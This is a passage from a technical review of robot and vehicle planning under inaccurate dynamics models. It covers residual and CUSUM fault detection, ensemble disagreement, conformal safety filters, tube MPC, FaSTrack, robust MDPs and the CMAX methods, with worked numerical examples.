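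DREAMS, the method Schmittle and colleagues propose, also generates 100 candidate routes from 100 maps, but then scores each route on 10,000 maps and picks the route with the lowest typical cost. At low noise, all the planners did about equally well because almost any sampled map was close to the truth. At high noise, DREAMS had the lowest combined cost of travel time and collisions, whether the collision penalty was small or large. It took about 60 times as long to plan as the single-map planner, though it could find the 100 routes in parallel. Using only 20 routes gave most of the benefit.

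For each route, DREAMS averages only the best 75 percent of the costs and ignores the worst quarter, which worst-case search would focus on. This optimism makes sense because many distant obstacles are sensor errors, and the vehicle can replan when it gets closer and sees better. The car in the braking task gets no such early information, so it has to prepare for the bad outcome.

Schmittle and colleagues also tested a planner that searches all routes for the one with the lowest expected cost, using nearly the same cost formula. It had many more collisions than DREAMS. The formula gives distant collisions a low weight, to avoid excessive caution about obstacles that may not exist. With any route available, the planner can pick one that probably leads through obstacles further on. DREAMS considers only routes that were best on some plausible map, so it is less able to exploit this flaw in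 the formula, much as a smaller set of policies can limit planner overfitting.

The maps came from real terrain, but the sensor errors are simulated and depend only on distance, so a hill does not hide what lies behind it. A collision is penalized but does not end the trip. The vehicle follows its chosen path exactly, without skidding, so the study tests determinization of the map but not of the vehicle's motion.

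### Measuring how rollout errors grow

In both driving studies, the planner needed predictions that stayed useful for several seconds. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022), Lambert, Pister and Calandra measured how quickly such predictions deteriorate. They simulated a linear system with three state variables, x' = Ax + Bu plus a little noise. The matrix A had ρ in every diagonal entry, random numbers between −1 and 1 above the diagonal, and zeros below it. If ρ is between −1 and 1, the system is stable and disturbances eventually die out. If ρ is outside that range, disturbances grow without limit. They trained neural networks on 100 recorded runs to predict one step ahead, then used the networks for long rollouts.

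When the system was clearly stable, the error grew for a short time and then levelled off. When ρ was below 0.25, making the system more stable hardly changed the result. As ρ approached 1, the error grew quickly to a much higher level. When ρ was above 1, the error became too large to plot.

Errors in a stable system can grow briefly before they shrink because the matrix entries above the diagonal pass errors from one state variable to another. Suppose these entries are all 1 and a prediction of the third variable is wrong by 1. With ρ = 0.5, the resulting error in the first variable reaches 2.25 after three steps and falls to about 0.2 after ten. With ρ = 0.9, the system is still stable, but the error reaches 31 after 19 steps before it starts to shrink. The simple rollout bound grows without limit in both cases because a single step can multiply an error by more than 1. The experiment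 supports the idea behind the bound, but long-run growth depends on ρ rather than on the most that a single step can multiply an error.

These curves reflect how a system amplifies errors more than how well neural networks learn. Lambert and colleagues drew a new matrix B for every run, so no single model could have learned what the actions do. When they set B to zero, the error fell by a factor of about 100. More noise raised the error but did not make it grow faster over the rollout. Going from 3 to 81 state variables had little effect on error growth, as long as they limited how strongly the variables affected one another.

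The comparison with very simple models shows that low prediction error can be misleading. A fitted linear model was about as accurate as the networks on this linear system, as one might expect. A model that always predicted a state of zero was about as accurate too, because the system is stable and its state stays near zero. That model is useless for planning because it predicts the same future for every action. A levelling off in the error can be equally unhelpful, since Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases it happened only once the predictions were already too inaccurate for control.

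They also tested their networks on recordings from two real machines, a 27-gram quadcopter and a walking robot. Over the same number of steps, the quadcopter predictions were clearly better when the recordings came from a slower control loop, although each step then covered more time. No type of model was best on every system, so a result for one robot is a poor guide to which model suits another. The tests measured only prediction, and neither machine flew or walked using plans made with the models.

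Networks that predict one step at a time were the usual choice in 2022. According to Lambert and colleagues, planners typically used them to look 20 to 30 steps ahead, with little testing of whether the model was accurate that far. Some researchers had already trained models on the error of whole rollouts instead, and Lambert had worked on a model that directly predicts the state at any chosen future time. That model required the controller to be a known formula, so planners could not use it to compare arbitrary sequences of actions. The 2026 block-prediction model by Song, Wang and Li removes this restriction.

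### Fitting a linear model to a helicopter

Accurate prediction matters most in the states that the planner's own policy visits. Ross and Bagnell tested this with a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The planner used a linear model, although the helicopter is nonlinear. The helicopter had to hover for 20 seconds in strong random disturbances and fly a "nose-in funnel", circling a vertical axis four times while pointing towards it.

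Some planners learned a model from a fixed source of data, such as an expert controller's flights or random states near the desired path. Others used Ross and Bagnell's iterative method, which adds flights by the latest policy to each batch. Both groups received the same amount of data, up to 5,000 recorded steps for the basic hovering task and 50,000 for the funnel. Ross and Bagnell repeated every experiment 20 times.

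The iterative method eventually performed well with every source of data in both manoeuvres. In hovering, the fixed-data method did so with only one of the three sources, and which one depended on the test, so an engineer would not know in advance which to choose. In the funnel, the iterative method also did better than the fixed-data method, and the initial model, a linearization around hovering flight, could not produce the manoeuvre at all.

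A second version of the hovering task delayed the controls by one step. The helicopter's motion then depended on an earlier command that was not part of the state, so no model of the chosen form could be exactly right. The iterative method still learned to hover and outperformed the expert, an LQR controller based on a linearization of the true dynamics at the hovering point. Disturbances kept pushing the helicopter away from that point, to states where the linearization was less accurate. A linear model fitted to the states the helicopter actually visited also had errors, but they were less harmful.

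An older form of the iterative method used the expert's flights only in the first batch. It improved at first and then plateaued, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of further expert data. As the planner's own flights accumulate, they outweigh the expert's, and the fitted model can become inaccurate in the states a better policy would visit. A policy-gradient method without a dynamics model improved only slightly with the same amount of data, and still did poorly with five times as much.

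These results depend on being able to fail safely while learning. When a training flight for the hovering task strayed too far from the target, Ross and Bagnell ended it and started another. A real helicopter would need a pilot or backup controller to recover from those states.

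## Experiments on detecting a wrong model during operation

Unlike Ross and Bagnell's simulated helicopter, a machine in regular use can't start over after a failure, so its planner must detect that the model is wrong while the machine can still recover. The most direct evidence is the residual, which is the difference between each new measurement and the model's prediction of it.

### Telling model error from noise

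Residuals are never exactly zero, even with a perfect model, because sensors are noisy and small disturbances push the system about. A residual test raises an alarm only when the residual is larger than this noise would normally explain. For one sensor, the test divides the residual r by σ, its standard deviation when the model is right, and squares the result. For several sensors the statistic is

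z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r,

where the covariance matrix Σ holds the expected size of each sensor's noise and how the noises vary together. If the noise is Gaussian, z follows the chi-squared distribution, so an engineer can choose a false-alarm rate and look up the threshold that gives it. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) shows that the average number of steps between false alarms is one divided by the rate. With one sensor, a threshold of 9 (three standard deviations) gives a false alarm on 0.27 percent of steps, or one in 370. Two sensors need a threshold of 11.8 for the same rate.

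These figures depend on a correct estimate of the noise. If the real standard deviation is 20 percent higher than assumed, false alarms come every 80 steps instead of every 370.

Testing one residual at a time works well for large, sudden errors, but a small persistent error can stay hidden in the noise. A detector can find it sooner by combining many residuals. A windowed chi-squared test, the subject of *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017), adds up the last several values of z. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S and updates it at each step by

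S ← max(0, S + r − k).

The allowance k makes the total drift back to zero when the residuals are only noise, but a persistent error larger than k makes the total climb until it crosses the threshold. A second total catches errors in the other direction. The survey *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) reports that tests that use a history of residuals are more sensitive and raise fewer false alarms, especially for faults that develop gradually.

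Suppose a car travels at a steady 20 m/s down a 5 percent slope that the planner's model omits. Ten times a second, the planner computes the residual, which is the difference between measured and predicted acceleration. The slope shifts every residual by 0.5 m/s², but vibration adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The table compares the single-residual test with a CUSUM that has an allowance of 0.25 m/s². The CUSUM figures are calculated with a standard approximation.

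| Average time between false alarms | Test | Readings to find the slope, on average | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 seconds | Single residual | 155 | 310 m |
| 37 seconds | CUSUM | 29 | 58 m |
| 1 hour | Single residual | 8,800 | 18 km |
| 1 hour | CUSUM | 65 | 130 m |

*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) describes how a lower threshold shortens the detection delay but increases false alarms. The size of this trade-off depends on the test. Making false alarms about a hundred times rarer only doubles the delay with CUSUM, but makes it 57 times as long with single residuals. If each alarm makes the car brake, one false alarm every 37 seconds is unacceptable, so the last row is the realistic one.

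The slope can cause a collision before the error is detected. At full braking the car slows at 7.5 m/s² instead of 8, so it needs 26.7 m to stop instead of 25. If the plan brakes at the last moment, the car hits the obstacle at 5 m/s. With half the slope, the hourly CUSUM would take about three times as long to detect the error, even after retuning.

### Widening the prediction of a walking person

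A residual test requires knowing how large the errors are when the model is right. For a model of human behaviour, their size may be unknown in advance and can differ from person to person. Fisac and colleagues therefore had their quadcopter estimate how far to trust its model of a person, and update that estimate several times a second.

The model assumes that people walk towards a goal by the shortest route, with some deviation. It gives each step a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is minus the total distance the person would walk by taking that step and then going straight to the goal. β is called the model confidence. At β = 0 all steps are equally likely, and at a high β the person almost always takes the most direct one.

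The planner loses confidence in its model much faster than it regains it. Suppose the goal is far away and the person can step 1 m forwards, backwards, left or right. A step to the left makes the trip about 1 m longer. Its probability is 0.005 percent at β = 10 and 25 percent at β = 0.05. If the planner starts out 99 percent sure that β = 10 is right and 0.05 is the only alternative, Bayes' rule cuts its confidence in β = 10 to 2 percent after a single step to the left. It then takes seven steps forwards to bring that confidence back above 99 percent. The actual planner used about ten values of β and gradually gave less weight to old observations.

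The planner uses its belief about β to predict where the person may be at each future moment. The prediction is a narrow path to the goal when β is probably high, and spreads in all directions when β is probably low. The planner rejects any point on a flight path where the predicted chance of a collision exceeds 1 percent. It checks each point separately, so the total risk along the path can be higher than 1 percent. Fisac and colleagues accept this because the quadcopter can replan as the person gets closer.

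The experiments used recordings of 48 walks by 16 people in three settings, replayed against a simulated quadcopter. The adaptive planner was compared with two planners that kept β fixed at 0.05 or 10. In the first setting, people walked straight to a known goal, and all three planners did about equally well. In the second, people walked round a coffee spill that was missing from the model. The adaptive planner almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the fixed planners, which both came closer to the person. In the third, people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one. All the planners kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

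The adaptive planner could be safer and faster because it kept clear of the person only while the predictions were poor. However, the recorded people could not react to the simulated quadcopter as real people would. Fisac and colleagues also flew a small real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration, so the comparison is based on the simulations. A low β also does not show what is wrong, so the planner responds to a spill in the same way as to an unknown goal.

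### When several models agree on the wrong answer

Residuals and β both depend on what has already happened. It is also useful to estimate whether a prediction is reliable before the planner acts on it. The usual method is to train several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their predictions. These tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to spread out where data are too scarce to constrain the networks to the same answer. The planner can treat a wide spread as a warning that the prediction may be unreliable.

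Checking whether networks disagree can miss a wrong model, because networks trained on the same data can share the same error. If five networks learn braking only from dry roads, all five will predict a deceleration of about 8 m/s² on a wet road that allows only 5 m/s². Their predictions will be almost identical, and each will be about 3 m/s² too high.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the algebra. It concerns ensembles of automated judges, but the same formula applies to any set of predictions. If each of J members has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the expected disagreement is

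σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

If five networks have uncorrelated errors, each with variance σ², their disagreement (the expected variance of their predictions around the ensemble mean) is 0.8σ², and averaging the predictions cuts the error variance to 0.2σ². If the correlation between errors is 0.95, disagreement falls to 0.04σ², while the error variance of the average rises to 0.96σ². The ensemble then looks far more reliable, even though averaging barely reduces the error. Measuring disagreement more precisely doesn't solve this, because an error shared by all the networks doesn't affect how much they disagree.

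In experiments, disagreement has often ranked predictions by error well without giving the size of the error. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) tested a published model of a four-legged robot with five prediction heads, which are separate output layers on a shared network. After 100 steps, or two seconds of motion, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Part of this correlation arises because both grow along a rollout; among predictions at the same depth in the same rollout, it was 0.42. Only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within the spread of the predictions, compared with about 68 percent if the spread had been a proper standard deviation. Reaching 68 percent would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100, so no single correction factor works for a whole rollout. These figures may make the model look better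 than it is, since its training data may have included the test recordings.

The ranking can also fail away from the training data, where it matters most for planning. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 for actions like those in training and 0.027 for random actions. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a driving simulation in which the learned model lost track of obstacles during its rollouts. Disagreement was no better than chance at detecting this, scoring 0.52 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

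In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found one way this can happen. They studied models that compress camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how that list changes. In four simulated control tasks, they started rollouts from states where disagreement was high. The disagreement soon fell to normal levels, although the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The rollouts seemed to drift back towards situations common in the training data, where the networks agree, while the simulated body went elsewhere. The models also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. Plots of the rollouts support this explanation, but Berger and colleagues call that part of their evidence qualitative.

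Singh also tested other signals that might reveal a bad rollout without new measurements. One was whether the predicted joint angles changed as the predicted joint speeds implied, which scored 0.54, close to chance. Another was how fast the model amplified small differences, which scored 0.50, worse than the 0.64 from counting the steps since the last measurement. Using the joint check to decide when to correct a rollout with the true state gave a final error 10 percent higher than making the same number of corrections on a fixed schedule. All of this was in simulation, with one robot and one gait.

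### An error set that grows after each miss

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) returns to measured error and uses it to adjust a safety filter. The filter also works with latent states. Before the robot acts, a learned model predicts the next latent state, and a learned value function V rates how safe that state is. In principle, a negative value means that no actions can prevent failure. If V is at or below a small positive threshold, the filter replaces the proposed action with one from a backup policy trained to avoid failure.

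The value function is trained on rollouts of the same model, so it inherits the model's mistakes. If the model predicts that a vase will stay upright when the real one would topple, the value will be too high. To correct for this, Cao and Bansal measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next camera image. They use these distances to set the radius of a ball around the next predicted state, called the error set, which should usually contain the state inferred from the next image.

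The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method that adjusts error limits from past hits and misses. At any time it is the distance that a fraction 1 − a of past errors stayed below. After each step, the filter updates a by

a ← a + 0.05 × (0.2 − miss),

where miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers a by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01, so the two balance when one step in five is a miss. Starting from a = 0.2, the radius covers 80 percent of past errors. After three misses in a row it covers 92 percent, and after five it has no limit. The large new errors also join the record, which widens the set further.

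A separate cap limits the radius, because a very large ball would include latent states that do not correspond to anything real. Cao and Bansal set the cap from errors in earlier test runs. The filter starts at the cap and reduces the radius as it gathers data.

The filter then searches the ball for the lowest value of V and uses it in place of the value at the predicted state. For example, if the state were only the distance to an obstacle, the predicted distance were 3 m and the ball's radius were 0.8 m, the filter would evaluate the action as if the robot might end up 2.2 m away. When predictions are good, the ball is small and the filter interferes little.

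### What the coverage guarantee promises

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the capped radius. With the settings for their simulated robot arm, and with at least 95 percent probability, the share of misses in a run of T steps is at most

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T.

The 0.2 is the target rate of misses, the 0.1 allows for errors beyond the cap, and the last term covers the time the method needs to adapt. For runs of up to 24 steps, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. It allows misses on 47 percent of steps in a 100-step run and 32 percent in a 1,000-step run. The hardware tests had a looser limit of 0.45 + 17/T, with a probability of at least 75 percent.

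The theorem limits the average number of misses but not when they occur, so they could all come as the robot passes an obstacle. It also assumes that the new run is statistically like the runs used to set the cap. A slippery floor breaks that assumption, and the filter can too if its recovery actions were missing from the earlier runs. A hit doesn't establish safety either, because V may be wrong at the true state. Cao and Bansal say that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

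The measured error is not a fully independent check on the model, because the system infers the current latent state from both the camera image and the prediction. If the image doesn't show what the model got wrong, the inferred state may stay close to the predicted one.

### A slippery car and two robot arms

Cao and Bansal first tested the method on a simulated car steering past obstacles. They trained the model on 1,500 runs, then added a zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The comparison included a filter without adaptation, one that treats states with high ensemble disagreement as unsafe, and the filter that Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) propose in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. This last filter uses the same kind of conformal update, but measures how much the safety estimate for an action drops once the next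 state is known.

In the run that Cao and Bansal describe, all three filters let the car crash. Ensemble disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone and stayed below its alarm threshold until the collision. Across the whole map, it was no higher inside the zone than outside. Huriot and colleagues' measure stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, because both estimates it compares came from a value function trained on the wrong model. By contrast, the gap between predicted and inferred states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. The error set grew, the pessimistic value fell, and the backup policy steered the car clear of a collision. This is a single run, so it illustrates how the methods can fail without establishing how often they do.

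The next test used a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Without any added fault, the new filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. Cao and Bansal then doubled or halved the model's time step, or delayed its camera images by two or four steps. With these faults, the new filter had the highest success rate. The ensemble filter had fewer failures, but it often classed ordinary states as unfamiliar and stalled the arm. The new filter left more tasks unfinished than it had without the faults, partly because the arm's ordinary policy had not been trained to resume after an intervention.

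In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded actions unless a filter intervened. Cao and Bansal tested each of the four filters on 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. In ordinary conditions, every filter prevented a good number of the failures. When the recording contained a sudden jerk that threw the tomato out of the pan, the filter without adaptation and Huriot and colleagues' filter prevented few failures, while the other two still prevented many. The difference was largest when the camera images were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, where the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one.

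Each condition had only 20 failed recordings, so small differences could be due to chance. A filter that prevents half of all failures on average would prevent between 6 and 14 of 20 in about 96 percent of such tests. Replays also don't show how an ordinary policy would respond after an intervention, which is where the ensemble filter had trouble in simulation. Searching for the worst state increased the computing time per step to 40 ms, compared with 17 or 18 ms for the other filters, but the arm's control loop allowed 67 ms.

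### Errors that show too late

A residual tests the model only for the states and actions that occur. The car on the wet road, for example, produced no useful residual until it braked hard. Braking hard for a tenth of a second 60 m from the obstacle would have exposed the error while the car still had 58 m left and needed less than 40 m to stop. But a certainty-equivalent planner would not make this test, because it never chooses an action in order to gain information.

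Cao and Bansal's filter has the same limit. Their car avoided a crash because it entered the slippery zone some distance before the obstacle. If the zone had begun right beside the obstacle, the first large error might have come too late for steering to prevent a collision. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a robot's model loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path. By the time the mistake is apparent, the delay in carrying out a new command may leave too little time to stop.

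An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough distance to respond. The car on the unmodelled slope travels 130 m on average before the CUSUM with one false alarm an hour detects the error, and it needs another 27 m to stop. The slope therefore has to begin about 157 m before the obstacle, although the car could stop in less than a fifth of that distance if its planner's model had included the slope. Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter flew at no more than 0.25 m/s and had to stay outside a square extending 15 cm to each side of the person. At top speed it takes 0.6 seconds to move 15 cm sideways, and a person walking at 1 m/s covers 60 cm in that time. If the person turns towards it from less than 60 cm away, even an immediate update of β comes too late.

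After an early alarm, the planner still needs a response, such as avoiding the transitions that proved wrong or refitting the model. The alarm also offers no protection before the first error. Cao and Bansal's filter is most cautious when it has no data and relaxes as predictions prove accurate, so after an hour on dry roads, a car using it would reach the first icy bend with a small error set.

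## Methods that keep the wrong model and change the plan

A planner can keep a model known to be wrong and allow for its errors in the plan. It can leave room for every error up to a stated size, which protects the machine from the start. Alternatively, it can wait until the model mispredicts the result of an action, then avoid that action in later plans. The second method needs no estimate of the error beforehand, but the error has to occur at least once.

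### Tightening the limits

Tube-based MPC predicts with a simple model and keeps the plan away from every limit by the largest error that can build up, while a feedback controller keeps that error small. Suppose unmodelled effects can shift the state of the one-state system x' = 1.2x + u by up to 0.1 per step in either direction. The planner computes a nominal path z as if there were no such effects, using z' = 1.2z + v. The machine then applies

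u = v − 0.79(x − z),

where the second term pushes the real state back towards the nominal path. With this gain, each step shrinks the distance between the two to 41 percent and adds at most 0.1, so a real state that starts within 0.17 of the nominal path never gets further away. This band around the path is the tube.

If the state has to stay below 1, the planner keeps the nominal path below 0.83 to allow for an error of up to 0.17. The feedback correction can change the planned action by up to 0.13, so if actions have to stay between −1 and 1, the planned actions have to stay between −0.87 and 0.87. Without feedback, the error would soon outgrow the limits and leave no room for a plan.

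The same margin can cover a wrong parameter. If the real coefficient is between 1.1 and 1.3 and the state stays between −1 and 1, the model's prediction of the next state is off by at most 0.1 because of the wrong coefficient.

The planner must also be able to find a plan at every later step. The rest of the previous plan is always available, because the real state is still inside the tube around it. The planner therefore only has to end each plan where the machine can stay within the tightened limits.

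### A simple planner for a complex vehicle

For nonlinear vehicles the tube is harder to compute. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) does most of the computation before the vehicle moves. Its planner uses a simple planning model, such as a point that can change velocity instantly. A more detailed tracking model describes how the real vehicle follows that point, including the effect of wind. The method computes a tracking error bound, the furthest the vehicle can be from the point, and the planner enlarges every obstacle by that distance.

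A vehicle on a straight line shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the planned point can move at up to 0.5 m/s and reverse instantly, while the vehicle can change its speed by at most 1 m/s each second. If the point keeps moving forward at 0.5 m/s, the vehicle has to match its speed to keep up. When the point reverses, the vehicle is moving at 1 m/s relative to it. The vehicle needs one second to match the point's velocity again, and in that time it moves 0.5 m relative to the point. The bound is 25 cm because the vehicle can do no better than trail the point by 25 cm before the reversal and end up 25 cm on the other side. Halving the planning speed would cut the bound to about 6 cm.

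Chen and colleagues find the bound for more complicated vehicles by treating the problem as a pursuit game. The vehicle chases the point as well as it can, while the point tries to escape and the wind blows in the worst direction. For each relative position and motion, they compute V, the largest distance that can occur between the vehicle and the point from then on. V never rises while the vehicle uses the best chasing controller, because the largest distance in the rest of the game can't exceed the largest in the whole game. If V starts at or below the bound, the vehicle stays within the bound. Tracking is only easier in practice, because planners don't try to escape and the wind is seldom at its worst. The vehicle needs the chasing controller only near the edge of the bound and can use any other controller elsewhere.

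This calculation took about 23 hours for a simulated car with five state variables that followed a planning model with three. During the drive, computing each plan took about 66 ms and looking up each chasing action took about 2 ms. The error bound was 0.065 units of length, and the actual error stayed below 0.05. Five variables are close to the limit for this way of computing the bound. Chen and colleagues could handle a quadcopter with ten variables only because its model splits into three independent parts with at most four variables each. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on the method, had already used a ten-variable quadcopter as its example.

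The quadcopter's error stayed below its 0.9 m bound even when the simulated wind always blew in the worst direction. But the simulated vehicle obeyed the tracking model exactly, so these tests confirm the calculation without showing that an actual quadcopter would stay within 0.9 m of its plan.

Some vehicles can't keep up with the planned point, so the distance between them has no fixed bound. For these vehicles, Chen and colleagues compute a bound that grows over the length of the plan. The vehicle also has to see obstacles early enough. If the planned point can stop instantly, the sensors need a range of one bound plus the distance the point covers in one planning step. If the planning model can't stop instantly, as with the braking car, a further method is needed to keep the vehicle safe.

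### When the probabilities are uncertain

Tubes and tracking bounds suit errors that shift the state by a limited distance. If an action has a few distinct outcomes, the model may instead have the wrong probabilities. A Markov decision process is a planning problem in which each action in each state has a known probability of leading to each next state. A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible probabilities P(s, a) for each state s and action a. The planner computes

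V(s) = minₐ max over p in P(s, a) of [c(s, a) + Σ p(s')V(s')],

where c is the cost of the action and the sum runs over the possible next states s'. V(s) is the lowest expected cost that the planner can guarantee from s. If the true probabilities are in the sets, the policy's real expected cost can't be higher, because the maximum already covers them.

In the earlier example, a robot chooses between a safe route of 15 steps and a short one of 10, on which a slip adds 100. Suppose it has slipped twice in 100 trials of the short route. A certainty-equivalent planner uses the estimated slip probability of 2 percent, which gives the short route an average of 12 steps, so it chooses that route. A robust planner uses the highest probability in the 95 percent confidence interval, 7 percent, which gives an average of 17 steps, so it takes the safe route. After 20 slips in 1,000 trials, the interval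 reaches only about 3 percent, and the robust planner switches to the short route. If it allowed for every probability from 0 to 1, it would consider only the worst outcome, as in the worst-case search of Villaflor and colleagues.

The equation uses the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. This lets the problem be solved one state at a time, but it can combine errors that never occur together. Suppose a drone flies out and back, ten minutes each way in still air, and a wind of unknown direction adds three minutes to one leg and takes two off the other. The round trip takes 21 minutes whichever way the wind blows. A planner that assumes the worst wind for each leg predicts 26 minutes, so it rejects the trip if the battery lasts 24. Sets that link the errors would avoid this, but they generally make the best policy much harder to compute.

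### What the margin costs and when it fails

All of these methods produce the same plan for the braking car. If the deceleration may be as low as 5 m/s², the car starts braking 40 m before the obstacle on every trip, no matter how rarely the road is wet.

Adding rarer conditions to the set makes the plan more cautious in all conditions. On ice that allows only 2 m/s² of braking, the car needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it braked at that rate on dry roads too, each stop would take almost four seconds longer than if it waited until it was 25 m from the stopping point and braked at 8 m/s². If its sensors could see only 60 m ahead, it could never drive faster than 15.5 m/s, even on dry roads.

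FaSTrack has a similar drawback. A quadcopter with a bound of 0.9 m can't plan a path through a gap narrower than 1.8 m, even on a calm day when it could fly through easily. Planning a slower flight reduces the bound but makes the trip longer. In robust LQR, the guarantee allows an extra cost proportional to the model error, so more data reduce the performance lost to caution. More data do not help if the designers keep the uncertainty set fixed.

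If reality lies outside the set, the guarantee no longer applies, and the consequences depend on the system. In the tube example, if the disturbance reaches 0.15 per step instead of 0.1, the error can reach 0.25, and a state planned at 0.83 can end up at 1.08, a small violation. The effect is larger in the example of the vehicle and the point if the actuator is half as strong as expected. After the point reverses, the vehicle travels 1 m relative to it instead of 0.5 m and ends up 75 cm away, three times the bound. A car that starts braking at 40 m and then meets the ice hits the obstacle at 15.5 m/s (56 km/h).

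A robust Markov decision process can also omit an outcome. If the model of a walking robot doesn't include falling down the stairs, none of the probability distributions in the set will account for it. Cao and Bansal's conformal error sets adapt to measured errors, but they too grow only after a prediction has failed.

### Avoiding actions that proved wrong

*Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) presents CMAX, a method for robots whose models are too complex to correct during operation. CMAX does not require a set of possible model errors. After each action, the program compares the resulting state with the model's prediction. If the two differ, it records that state and action as a wrong transition and adds a large penalty to its cost. The planner then finds a new plan from the robot's current state, using the same dynamics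 model.

The penalty for a known wrong transition is |S|, the number of states. Each ordinary action costs at most 1, so a path that never visits the same state twice costs less than |S| if it has no known wrong transitions. Any such path therefore has a lower cost than a path with a known wrong transition.

Vemula and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the goal within |S|² steps, provided that its initial cost estimates are never too high and are consistent with one another. If the planner has time to search all states before each action, the limit is

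|S| × (|X| + 1),

where |X| is the number of wrong transitions. After a full search, the robot follows the best path in the penalized model until it reaches the goal or discovers another wrong transition. Each such stretch takes at most |S| steps, and there are at most |X| discoveries. With 100 states and five wrong transitions, the robot needs no more than 600 steps.

The proof assumes that there is always a route from the robot's current state to the goal that avoids every transition already known to be wrong. This is hard to check in advance. Vemula and colleagues give the example of a spring-loaded door that the model treats as an ordinary one. Every push has an unexpected result, so the planner eventually penalizes every action that could open the door.

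In large state spaces, the robot can't discover every wrong transition one by one, so CMAX also penalizes the same action in all states within a chosen distance of the one where it failed. The guarantee then requires a route that stays at least that far from every known error. In simulations, a large distance penalized good actions too, while with a very small one the robot had to discover too many errors.

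### Tests with a heavy object and a dead joint

Vemula and colleagues tested CMAX on a PR2, a research robot with two arms. In one task, an arm had to carry an object past an obstacle. In the model, the object was light and the shortest path went over the obstacle. When the object was a dumbbell, the joints reached their torque limits and the arm could not lift it high enough. The planner penalized the failed lifts and routed the dumbbell behind the obstacle instead. The task took 36 steps and 25.8 seconds with the dumbbell, compared with 26 steps and 22.8 seconds with a light wooden block.

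In the other task, the arm's shoulder lift joint did not work, but the model assumed that it did. The arm reached its target with the remaining joints in 13 steps and 32.4 seconds, compared with 10 steps and 25.8 seconds when the joint worked. The paper gives only one time for each condition, so these tests show that CMAX can work on a real robot but not how reliably it does so.

CMAX reached the goal in all ten simulated trials with a dead joint, while a planner that corrected its model reached it in three. That planner also differed in storing its cost estimates separately for each state, so the gap doesn't come only from how the two treated model errors. In another simulated task, a gripper pushed a cube past obstacles that were missing from the model. CMAX succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, and a planner that knew about the obstacles succeeded in 17. Two planners that learned corrections to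 the model succeeded in 10 and 3. They needed many examples to learn a correction, whereas CMAX can penalize a transition after one.

Correcting the model works better than keeping it when the model is easy to correct. Vemula and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, some of them icy. Moving left or right on ice carried the robot two cells instead of one, but the initial model had no ice. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal. Q-learning uses no dynamics model and learns the long-term cost of each action from experience.

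| Icy cells | CMAX | Correcting the model | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | 78 | 3,914 |
| 40% | 231 | 219 | 1,220 |
| 80% | 2,869 | 2,185 | 996 |

The difference between 231 and 219 is within the sampling error. With 80 percent ice, CMAX, which avoids transitions the model gets wrong, took about 30 percent more steps than correcting the model did, and both did worse than using no model.

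### Using transitions that the model gets wrong

Some tasks can't be done without a transition that the model predicts incorrectly. For example, if the PR2 had to put the dumbbell on a higher table, every route would involve lifting it. Penalties from earlier attempts would also accumulate, so CMAX could get worse each time it repeated the task.

*CMAX++* (Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev, 2020) replaces the fixed penalty with a learned value. When the model predicts a transition wrongly, the program stores the cost of the action plus the estimated cost of reaching the goal from the state the robot actually reached. The planner uses this value for that transition and the model for everything else. If a slip on ice brings the robot closer to the goal, the value is low and later plans can include the slip.

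CMAX++ therefore does not need a route that avoids all known errors, but it does need an optimistic model, meaning one that never overestimates the cost of the best route from any state. A model that treats a heavy object as light meets this condition. With suitable initial estimates, the robot then reaches the goal on every repetition, and after enough repetitions it follows the best path. Each repetition is proved to take at most |S|³ steps, where |S| is the number of states, so the limit for 100 states is a million steps. The limit is this high because the robot may have to learn many values by experience.

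An adaptive version combines the two methods by taking the action CMAX would choose unless its estimated cost exceeds a set multiple of the CMAX++ estimate. It lowers this multiple every repetition or every few repetitions, so the robot at first avoids transitions where the model is wrong and later learns to use them.

Vemula and colleagues had a simulated arm lift a heavy object to a higher table 20 times, in five set-ups. The step counts are averages over successful attempts.

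| Method | Successes, 1st repetition | Successes, 20th repetition | Steps, 1st | Steps, 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
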